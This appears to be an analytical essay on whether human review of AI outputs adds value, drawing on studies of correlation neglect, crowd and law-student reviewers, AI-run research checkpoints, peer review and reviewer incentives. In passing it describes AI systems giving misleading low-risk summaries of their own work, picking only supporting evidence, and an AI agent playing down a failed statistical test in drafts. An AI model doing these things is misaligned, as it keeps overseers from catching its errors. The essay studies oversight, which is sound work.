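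Part of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. Song used software to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and did not check the matches by hand. Two unrelated reviews with the same individual success rates would have found about 64% of the errors, more than the mixed pair found. Companies have a good reason to use more than one model, since different models miss partly different errors, but this does not justify adding a person who knows only the models' verdicts.

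### Evidence that the AI retrieves

The AI adds new information when it finds an old incident report that the agent never opened, because that report was not part of X when the agent wrote the change. People seem to recognise the value of such material. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who used an AI fact-checker cared most about the evidence behind its answers, whether or not they also got an explanation.

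Checking the source can make even a closely related model a good reviewer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had one Claude model review financial briefs drafted by another. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' official filings, which were published after the models' training data was collected. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

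The failures came from reviews in which the reviewing model looked nothing up. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When told that the rate was 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. This followed from the instructions, which penalized each lookup and each missed error so that a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

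Lijo tested only one AI model, and people may respond differently. But the result shows how a false claim about reliability can cause a review to fail when it would otherwise have worked. Such a claim could easily appear in an AI's summary of its own output. If the AI describes the change as low-risk, the engineer may decide not to open the files that would show otherwise.

The AI's choice of evidence creates a further problem. Suppose ten old reports bear on whether the change is safe. Eight of them support the change if it is safe, and three do if it is unsafe. The engineer reads three reports, and all three support the change. If someone picked them at random, this result is 56 times as likely when the change is safe as when it is unsafe, which is strong evidence. But if the AI searched for supporting reports, it could have found three in either case, so these three would be no evidence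 that the change is safe. Reading the reports more carefully won't show the engineer how they were chosen.

The engineer could help by choosing what to search for, asking to see every report on the topic, or telling the AI to search for reasons why the change might fail. These contributions come from knowing where to look. But once the AI has the reports, it can reconsider the change itself, and the engineer who reads them has no information that the AI lacks.

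### Observations that the AI interprets

The wrong date on the invoice, by contrast, is private information in the original sense, because the engineer saw it and the AI did not. The AI's interpretation may help the engineer see what the date means, for example that the program now uses the wrong time zone. But the interpretation adds no information about Y beyond what the date and X already provide.

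As with experts' notes, the engineer could report the date without making the decision. An agent that can run the program may discover without help that the date is wrong.

A reviewer who asks the AI to interpret an observation may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a nurse suspects internal bleeding because a patient is confused and pale. The nurse types this in, and the AI replies that bleeding is likely. The nurse may now think that two sources agree, even though the AI's answer rests largely on the nurse's own report. The radiologists who saw an AI's predictions from the same X-ray made a similar mistake.

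### Shared cues and double counting

The nurse's mistake is an example of correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, calculates how much accuracy is lost to this mistake. In their model, someone has to estimate a number, Y. There are many cues, each a noisy reading of Y, and the noise in one cue is unrelated to the noise in the others. The human and the AI each have some of the cues, and their cues may overlap.

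Precision measures how much a set of cues reveals, and it grows in proportion to the number of cues. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the human's cues, and τ_A that of the AI's. The mean squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the human alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has.

The AI reports the average of its cues, and an ideal decision-maker allows for the overlap when combining it with the average of their own. For this person, the AI's answer adds a precision of

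(1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

to what the human already had. Now suppose that all of the reviewer's cues came from the AI, as in the first two rows of the engineer's table. Then λ equals τ_H/τ_A, and the expression simplifies to τ_A − τ_H. The total precision is τ₀ + τ_H + (τ_A − τ_H), which is τ₀ + τ_A. Even a perfectly rational reviewer only matches the AI alone.

A reviewer who neglects the overlap does worse. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, Amin and colleagues show that this reviewer's error is

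1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

Suppose the AI has four cues and the reviewer has two. Every cue has a precision of 1, and τ₀ is also 1.

| Reviewer's two cues | AI alone | Ideal reviewer with AI | Reviewer who neglects overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both came from the AI | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| One came from the AI, one is private | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| Both are private | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

In the first row, the reviewer who neglects the overlap makes the AI's answer worse. The formulas imply that this happens however many cues the AI and the reviewer have, as long as all the reviewer's cues came from the AI. One private cue is enough here to reverse the result, even though the reviewer still counts the other cue twice. The reviewer's error without the AI's answer would be 0.333 in every row. A company that compared its reviewers with and without AI assistance would therefore see a large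 improvement, and could easily miss that the AI alone would do better in the first row.

Amin and colleagues also work out which arrangement is best for a person who neglects correlation. The following ranges are for τ₀ = τ_H = 1.

| Overlap λ | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | τ_A below 2.6 | τ_A above 2.6 |
| 60% | τ_A below 0.4 | τ_A from 0.4 to 1.2 | τ_A above 1.2 |
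| 90% | τ_A below 1 | Never | τ_A above 1 |

When the overlap is more than half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because it adds little new information and the person counts the shared information twice. A stronger AI helps, at least for a while, but a strong enough AI does better alone. Amin and colleagues call automation unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. In their model, this results from correlation neglect, since an ideal decision-maker never does worse than the AI.

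The overlap coefficient, λ, can mislead an institution that is deciding whether to use human review. It measures the share of the AI's information that the reviewer already has, but the value of review depends on how much the reviewer knows that the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI has 40 cues and the reviewer's only information is two of them, learned from the AI's summary. Then λ is 5%. That low overlap seems to favor review, but the reviewer adds nothing because the AI already has both cues.

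It is less clear how much people neglect correlation in practice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, extends the model so that people can give the AI too little weight as well as ignore overlap. The paper applies this model to data in which people answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an AI. People with GPT-4o, now an old model, were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Participants gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap.

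In that study, trusting the AI too little was the bigger mistake. But the estimated overlap between people's information and GPT-4o's was only 7%, so people had little shared information to count twice, and they had formed their own answers before seeing the AI's. We can therefore learn little from the study about an engineer whose only source is the AI's summary, because the AI already has all of that engineer's information.

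Kong and colleagues recommend training AI systems to supply what people lack instead of repeating what they already know. A company could apply the same idea in reverse to review, by pointing the reviewer to what the AI lacks. The agent could list the facts it couldn't check, such as the terms of customers' contracts, and the engineer could start with those.

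## Experiments on people reviewing AI outputs

Pointing reviewers to what an AI could not check helps only if they then catch its mistakes. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often people catch AI mistakes. In most of them, people judged the same material as the AI, so the mistakes they caught are evidence of extra scrutiny (a second look by someone who makes different mistakes) but usually not of private information.

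### People and models make different mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers paid 416 people recruited through the website Prolific to judge 3,957 items from eight data sets. Some items were questions about whether an AI assistant had deceived someone, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Others tested reasoning, factual knowledge or knowledge of different cultures. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same items.

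The published percentages imply the following results for Sonnet.

| | Humans right | Humans wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so someone who always knew which answer to follow would be right 78.0% of the time. To improve on Sonnet, a reviewer would have to take opportunities at only 1.2 times the rate at which risks turned into bad overrides. That required ratio is lower than in any of the four clinical data sets described earlier where the AI was more accurate.

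The target is this easy partly because of how Shi and colleagues chose the items. They considered more than 40 existing tests and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%, since a near-perfect model leaves people little to correct. They rejected one test, on finding hidden backdoors in code, where the screening model was right 95.8% of the time. Suppose people reviewing a model that accurate corrected 37% of its errors and wrongly disagreed with 24% of its correct answers, as they did here. The opportunity would be about 1.5% and the risk about 23%, so a reviewer would need a ratio of about 15. The 12.7% therefore describes tasks that were hard for these models, and we should not expect it in everyday work.

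Some of the 12.7% is also luck, since about half of the items had only two possible answers. But the humans were not just guessing, since they were right on 64.6% of the items set aside for testing, almost as often as Gemini (64.9%). On seven of the eight data sets, they also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for the humans and a model, and 0.60 for the two models. A group of people can therefore correct errors that a second model of similar accuracy misses.

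The raters seldom added a fact that the models lacked. In one data set, each question about a culture came with four answers to mark as true or false, and in 93% of the questions exactly one was true. Among the questions that only the raters or only Sonnet got right, the raters were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked more than one answer as true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, the raters were right 20 times and Sonnet 133 times. The raters may have expected one correct answer, as in most quizzes. These 96 corrections make up about a fifth of the total, and a developer could perhaps have gained many of them by telling Sonnet that usually only one answer is true.

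On the robot tasks, people were more cautious than Sonnet. Among tasks described in detail, they correctly refused 48 dangerous ones that Sonnet accepted, but they also refused 15 safe ones that Sonnet correctly accepted. Some of this difference may reflect people's view of which mistake is worse, as with the emergency doctors who admitted most patients. People's skill seems to have been more distinctive in judging honesty. In one group of items, an AI trading agent reported to its manager after receiving insider tips. People correctly accepted 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and made the reverse mistake only twice.

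The raters were crowd workers, and experts might have corrected more errors. But a review step often has only one reviewer, who would probably do worse than a group of three. On the culture questions, individuals were right about 60% of the time and groups of three 71%.

### AI help reduced the number of corrections

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI assistance. In the first, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers for which its confidence was high. Raters could change those answers. They then filled in the rest and reviewed the result.

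| | Right overall | Right when the model was wrong | Right when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet: no help | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Compared with Sonnet: suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Compared with Gemini: no help | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Compared with Gemini: smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

The last column is calculated from the other published figures. Both kinds of help made people more accurate where the model was already right and much less accurate where it was wrong. The smaller questions raised reviewers' overall accuracy but made them less useful as a check on Gemini, which a company that measured only overall accuracy would miss. Someone who always knew whether to follow the reviewer or the model would be right about 71% of the time with the smaller questions, down from 76.6% without them. With Sonnet's suggested answers, the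 figure falls from 78.0% to about 72%.

In one item, for example, a user asked an AI assistant which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the assistant gave an answer that made sense only if the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions accepted its argument that the assistant had told the truth, even though the suggestions included the correct reading as an alternative. Across the deception items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time.

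The smaller questions were meant to draw on people's own judgment, but Gemini had already filled in 96% of them for the culture questions, so raters were mostly reading a chain of Gemini's opinions. Like the engineer who reads only an AI's summary, they added little new information about the outcome, and the help replaced some of their independent judgment.

Part of the drop in accuracy came from the assistants' lack of web search. On one set of factual questions, which the models had used search to answer themselves, suggested answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points. The lack of search cannot explain the whole pattern, because help also made people worse at spotting dangerous robot tasks, where search should matter little. On the detailed robot tasks, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions.

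The comparison was also not properly randomised. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. If the only difference were that the assisted groups had weaker raters, we would expect lower accuracy on both kinds of items. Instead, accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong. This suggests that the help caused these changes, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

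An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder version of this problem. It compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Almost all of the clear benefit came from questions the model got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. Where it was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. With this help, people were about as accurate as the model alone, which scored 37.7%.

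Xu and colleagues also tried splitting tasks into smaller questions. This helped with reading comprehension and factual research but did not help with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model could produce questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, and a reviewer who answered them all correctly would still miss the deception.

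### Choosing whom to follow

A company could collect human and AI answers separately and use a routing rule to choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested this in 260 configurations, each combining a data set, a measure of confidence, a way of adjusting that measure, and a pairing of people with a model. On average, the chosen answers were 0.3 points less accurate than those from the better of the two sources alone.

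This average is hard to interpret because it is biased in both directions. For each configuration, the researchers report the rule that did best on the test items, which makes routing look better than it would in practice. But they compare it with whichever source was better on that data set, which makes routing look less useful than it would be to a company that didn't know in advance which source to use. When they pooled all the test items, a simple rule that followed either Sonnet or the unassisted humans, depending on which gave more consistent answers, raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. The gain was statistically significant, but always making the right choice between the two would have raised accuracy to 79.1%.

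Routing achieved so little because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct one 73% of the time. Agreement among the human raters was higher for the correct answer 64% of the time. The models were also consistently wrong on some of the most important items. In 39 cases involving dangerous robot tasks, the humans were right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule kept Sonnet's answer in those cases because no signal favored the humans. Shi and colleagues also tried to predict errors from the internal workings of a smaller open model, but none of those methods consistently beat the better source.

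Xu and colleagues studied a harder case, in which GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and groups of people 49.9%. The groups were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all items, which implies that the reverse was true on about 28%. To break even, a reviewer would therefore have to be about three times as likely to override the model in the first case as in the second. Routing some items to the groups raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was much too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance.

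*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on a narrower task, checking facts in AI outputs. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. Rishub Jain helped lead all three studies, so they are not fully independent, but the later results are less favorable than the first. A routing rule that works for checking facts may not work for detecting deception.

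### When reviewers can check the source

AI assistance produced much better results in a study of court cases. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. The court must first check that the claim meets legal requirements, such as that the debt is not too old. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each.

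Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request for a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. They then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each requirement, it selects relevant passages, confirms that they appear in the case file, and then writes a recommendation. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page.

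The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, either with or without the assistant. The approximate totals below are derived from the published rates, based on 204 case reviews in each group and seven requirements per case.

| Who decides | Defects found (of 89) | Valid items wrongly rejected (of 1,339) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 67 | 144 | 88% |
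| Students with the assistant | 75 | 76 | 94% |
| Approving everything | 0 | 0 | 94% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving everything would score as well as the assisted students did, while finding no defects. The number of defects found and the number of valid items wrongly rejected are more useful measures, and the assistant improved both. With the assistant, students found more defects and wrongly rejected about half as many valid items. They also took 26% less time per requirement. There were few defects, so the improvement in finding them is less certain than the reduction in wrong rejections.

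The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. The students who used it did one to three points better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements. This advantage was not statistically significant, but most studies have found that people working with a more accurate AI do worse than the AI alone. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some that unassisted students would have avoided.

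The most obvious difference from the experiment by Shi and colleagues is that the students could check the assistant's claims against a source. If the assistant reported that the last payment was in December 2022, they could open the complaint and read the date. This was much faster than searching the whole file, and files averaged 55 pages. The assistant helped most with requirements that involved such searches. For example, it reduced students' errors in checking the outstanding balance by 62%. Sonnet's justifications gave the crowd workers arguments to consider but no new evidence to check. The workers had no source to consult when the question was which of two replies a stranger had preferred.

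However, reviewers can miss a mistake even when they have access to the source. The raters who missed the deceptive answer about gender had the whole, short conversation in front of them. They needed someone to point out that two messages contradicted each other, but Sonnet gave them a persuasive reason to ignore the contradiction. A citation helps when it leads the reviewer to the passage that would expose a mistake.

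Worledge and colleagues did not test recommendations without citations, so we cannot tell how much the citations contributed. The students were also trained for the task and worked with an assistant that was more accurate than they were on every requirement. Jain and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they compared different kinds of help on the same task. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. This supports giving reviewers material to judge for themselves without the AI's conclusion, which the court's assistant included.

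The students in the court study had the same files as the assistant, so the study shows the effect of extra scrutiny but not of private information. A second AI might have caught some of the same mistakes. The study also doesn't show how reviewers would behave after months of use, because the students worked with the assistant for only one session. Unlike the physicians whose AI kept getting worse, they never had to notice a decline in its performance. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

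### Human checkpoints in AI-run research

A reviewer can also stop a project before the AI finishes it. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, studied this with a system of AI agents that carries out social science research, from choosing a question to writing the paper. In the main experiment, the agents worked alone in 100 runs, and 72 of the papers had at least one critical failure, such as an invented reference or a causal claim that the data could not support. Failures fell to 16 in another 100 runs, in which fixed code handled the data and the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the final paper.

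The headline comparison cannot separate the people from the code, so Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more trials that varied each change independently.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| AI-written code | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

Removing the human checkpoints from the full system raised failures from 4 to 7, which could easily be chance. If we combine the rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with human approval and 21 of 40 without it. This suggests that the checkpoints helped, but it is much weaker evidence than the drop from 72 to 16.

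The way the researchers counted failures also favors the checkpoints. If a person refused to approve a flawed paper, the run counted as a success because the system had contained the problem, so a person who rejected everything would have a perfect record. Of the 100 runs with both changes, 35 lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures. People must therefore have stopped at least 19 runs with unsound methods. The system also improved the work itself, since 65 runs had a credible method, compared with 31 when the agents worked alone.

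In one case, the agents tried to measure how a health insurance scheme in rural China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. A standard statistical test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison could not isolate the scheme's effect. In early drafts, the AI played this down and tried to repair the analysis. The person in charge eventually refused to approve the paper. The test result was in the AI's own output, so the reviewer contributed extra scrutiny rather than private information. A simple rule that stopped any project with a failed test would have had the same effect.

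The people at the checkpoints might also have used private information, such as a researcher's experience with an unusual data set. The failure rate fell most, from 88% to 16%, on a population register from Qing-dynasty China that AI models had probably seen little about. But the fixed code may explain this drop just as well as the human review does, and Zhu and colleagues did not record what the people knew, how long they spent or why they approved each step.

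### Scientists and AI as peer reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares human experts' pre-publication reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI models. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from these reviews on whether they were correct, important and supported by evidence. The study shows what human reviewers add to an AI's review of the same work, though it does not directly test people reviewing AI outputs, because humans wrote the papers.

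GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated highest on each paper. GPT-5.2 was less often correct (86% against 92%), but its correct criticisms were more often important. However, the researchers limited each AI to five criticisms per paper, while the best human reviewers could write as many as they wanted, so the percentages don't measure total contribution. The best human reviewers made more minor points, but also about twice as many good ones, with 544 ratings that met all three standards against 259 for GPT-5.2.

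People and AI found partly different problems. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. The three AI models together missed about 41% of the human criticisms that met all three standards. This does not mean that the humans had private information about those points, since any competent additional reader seems to find something new. A second human repeated only 26% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI repeated 27%.

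Once one AI has reviewed a paper, a second AI is less likely than a human to add new criticisms. When Kim and colleagues compared individual criticisms by two different AI models, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, so each match made up a larger share of the pairs. Still, the gap is consistent with the evidence that different models tend to make the same errors. An editor who has three AI reviews would probably gain more from a human review than from a fourth AI review.

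The AI models had an advantage in work that people find tedious. They checked whether the computer code submitted with a paper matched the text. One of the scientists found this impressive and admitted to rarely doing this check because it takes so long.

The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviews, made in 54 comments, was that an AI had misunderstood what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep this material internally and are not expected to publish it. This complaint is closer to a case of private information, because the AI had read the manuscript correctly but lacked, or failed to use, something the specialist knew about the field.

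Even this example is not clear-cut, because the specialist was partly deciding what counts as a flaw. Someone who cares more about open science might side with the AI. Two scientists who rated the same criticism disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct, about as often as they judged GPT-5.2 to be wrong. The convention is also easy to write down, so a journal could give the AI a page of such conventions for each field and see how many of the mistaken criticisms disappear.

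## Deciding whether to keep a human review step

A journal could test one alternative to a human reviewer by giving its AI a page of conventions for each field. A company can test several at once by auditing a single review step.

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI to draft answers to clients' tax questions, and an adviser must approve, correct or reject each draft before the client sees it. The AI drafts 10,000 answers in a quarter. The firm could audit this step as follows:

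1. Define a serious error in writing, for example advice that would cost the client more than $1,000, whether through a false statement or an omission.
2. Have the adviser read the draft and the client's documents, then record a verdict and a reason. Only afterwards show the AI's explanation, its confidence and any automated checks, and record the verdict again.
3. Have other tax experts research the question afresh, without seeing the draft or the verdict, for every rejected draft and a random sample of approved ones. Compare their answers with the drafts.
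4. Test whether the first verdict adds information about errors beyond the AI's own confidence.
5. Count good and bad overrides.
6. Try the alternatives on the same drafts.

The first verdict shows what the advisers knew without the AI's help, and the second shows whether the explanation led them to drop correct objections. The firm also has to make sure the first verdict is the adviser's own. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a news report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

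Step 3 includes approved drafts because they contain the errors that advisers missed. Suppose the advisers reject 400 drafts, and the experts check all 400 and one in eight of the rest.

| First verdict | Drafts | Drafts checked | Serious errors found | Estimated errors in all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 400 | 400 | 120 | 120 |
| Approved | 9,600 | 1,200 | 10 | 80 |

The AI made a serious error in about 2% of its drafts, and the advisers caught about 60% of those errors. Because the experts found only 10 errors among the approved drafts, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 45% and 76%. A firm that checked only the rejected drafts could not estimate this rate.

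For step 4, the firm could run ExpertTest on pairs of drafts with the same topic and the same AI confidence. If the verdicts add information, the recorded reasons help explain why. Perhaps 30 of the 120 catches relied on private information in the strict sense, meaning facts the AI did not have, such as a client's plan to move abroad. The other 90 relied on documents the AI had read.

A justified rejection counts as a good override only if the adviser's correction is right. Suppose the advisers fixed 105 of the 120 errors, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 7 of the 280 drafts they rejected needlessly. If all errors are equally serious, review prevented a net 98 errors in 10,000 drafts. If preventing an error is worth $5,000, the firm can spend up to $49 per draft on review before it loses money, including the cost of time spent on needless corrections.

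### Comparing the alternatives

The simplest alternative is to give the AI the facts that only the advisers had. The firm could add a question about planned moves to its client form, or have the AI ask clients about them. The firm would need to test this on the next quarter's questions, because it chose those facts after seeing which ones mattered in this quarter's drafts.

The firm could also have a model from another developer check each draft. Suppose this model flags 68 of the 120 errors that the advisers caught and 4 of the 10 that the experts found among approved drafts. Each of those 4 represents 8 errors, so the model would flag about 100 of all 200 errors. Finally, advisers could read only the drafts that a rule fixed in advance marks as risky. Suppose the rule marks 2,000 drafts, which contain 42 of the 52 errors that only the advisers caught.

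| Arrangement | Errors flagged (of about 200) | Drafts an adviser reads |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers only | 120 | 10,000 |
| Second model only | 100 | 0 |
| Second model, and advisers on every draft | 152 | 10,000 |
| Second model, and advisers on 2,000 drafts | 142 | 2,000 |

The advisers catch 120 errors, but if the firm uses the second model, only 52 of those would be missed without human review. Advisers find one of these 52 for every 48 drafts they read in the selected group, and one for every 800 in the rest. The firm might well keep reviewing the selected group and stop reviewing the rest. It should compare false alarms before making that change. Afterward, it should still check a small random sample of the rest, since the selection rule may work less well on next year's questions.

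### How rare errors change the audit

To estimate a catch rate to within 10 percentage points either way, the firm needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

errors whose existence it has established independently of its reviewers. The calculation uses the usual 95% confidence level and the least favorable case, a catch rate of 50%. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, a random sample of 4,800 drafts would include about 96. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the sample has to grow to 96,000, and no firm could pay experts to research that many questions again.

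The firm could instead plant 96 errors among ordinary drafts and count how many the advisers catch, as long as it removes any they miss before clients see the drafts. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to obtain such errors. A company can alter a correct output, though the result may not resemble the model's real mistakes. Or it can reuse old mistakes that people have corrected. These are realistic, but people were able to catch them, so a test built from them would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Adding errors that experts found in approved drafts would reduce this bias.

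### Why review weakens as AI improves

If the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the advisers still catch 60% of errors, they will catch 12 per quarter instead of 120, with the same amount of reading. They may also become less likely to notice each error. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (*Nature*, 2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Tax advice is not a visual search, so the size of the effect may be quite different. But Agarwal and colleagues found something similar in their fact-checking experiment, where people put in less effort when they saw that the AI was confident.

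Reviewing only risky drafts and planting errors both help here, because they make errors more common among the drafts that people read.

A company could pay reviewers more to stay attentive, but the pay required may rise as the AI improves. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a rational company may delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

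Yin and colleagues generalise the result with a model in which the AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share q(e) of the errors at a personal cost of c(e). In their simple example, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If the company pays R for each correct final output, effort affects the reviewer's pay only when the AI has made an error, so the reviewer chooses e = Rp. To make reviewers catch half the errors, R must be 5 when the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time, and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of final outputs, the required pay grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, though more complicated rules might slow the growth.

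The proposed solution is to pay reviewers for catching planted errors. If the company plants an error with probability ρ and pays a bonus b for each one caught, the reviewer chooses e = ρb. With errors planted in 5% of outputs and a bonus of 10, reviewers again catch half the errors. The bonuses cost an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per output, however good the AI becomes.

The paradox depends on paying reviewers for accuracy, which is expensive because most of the money rewards outputs that the AI got right by itself. In the same example, a company could instead pay only for real AI errors that reviewers catch, which would also cost 0.25 per output on average. But when the AI errs 0.1% of the time, the reward would have to be 500, and a reviewer would earn it once in 2,000 outputs. Few people would stay alert for such a rare reward, which is a good practical reason to plant errors. The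 model also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct output. In practice, a bonus for catches would encourage them to reject too much, so the company would have to deduct pay for needless rejections.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

Even well-paid reviewers have only so many hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that human review can be meaningful only if

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time that a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. If V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year while C grows by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. Hiring postpones this surprisingly little. With the load growing at 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years. Cutting the load by 95% once and for all buys 11.4 years.

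When this happens, institutions usually keep approving things but spend less time on each one. Naito cites a study of US patent examiners whose promotions reduced their time per application. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents' average validity was lower. Workloads can also rise suddenly. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

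Naito limits the argument to fields that meet four conditions: errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation answers for errors, and anyone can submit work. Patent offices, courts and journals meet all four. Most companies do not, because they decide how many outputs their own AI produces. Anthropic, for example, could slow its coding agents down if its reviewers fell behind, but a patent office cannot slow down its applicants.

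The argument also depends on how the review time L changes. Naito's simulations assume it grows by 10–40% a year, though Naito acknowledges there is no direct evidence for this. AI assistance might reduce it instead. In the study of default judgments, law students with an AI assistant took 26% less time per requirement. If review time would otherwise grow by 30% a year, a single reduction of that size would offset just over a year of growth. Better tools would have to cut review time by 23% every year to offset the growth entirely.

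The capacity argument also assumes that a person must check every output. Naito considers whether AI could check AI, and answers that someone would then have to verify the AI checker. This is right, but a person can verify the checker without reading everything it has checked. A random sample of 4,800 outputs measures its accuracy almost equally well whether it has checked 100,000 outputs or ten million. So the capacity argument is a strong objection to having people approve every output, but a much weaker one to human oversight by sampling.

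However, sampling measures failures without preventing them, and Naito argues that the total number of failures is what matters when each one is severe. If applications to a regulator triple while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. An institution may then have to limit how many submissions it accepts. Naito proposes limiting submissions per person, capping reviewers' hours, and planting errors to detect any decline in the reviewers' work.

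### The case for removing routine approval

Some companies have concluded that people should stop approving AI actions one at a time. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports on a June 2026 interview *The Register* held with Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security. Brandwine compared reviewers to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop after weeks of false ones. He said people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

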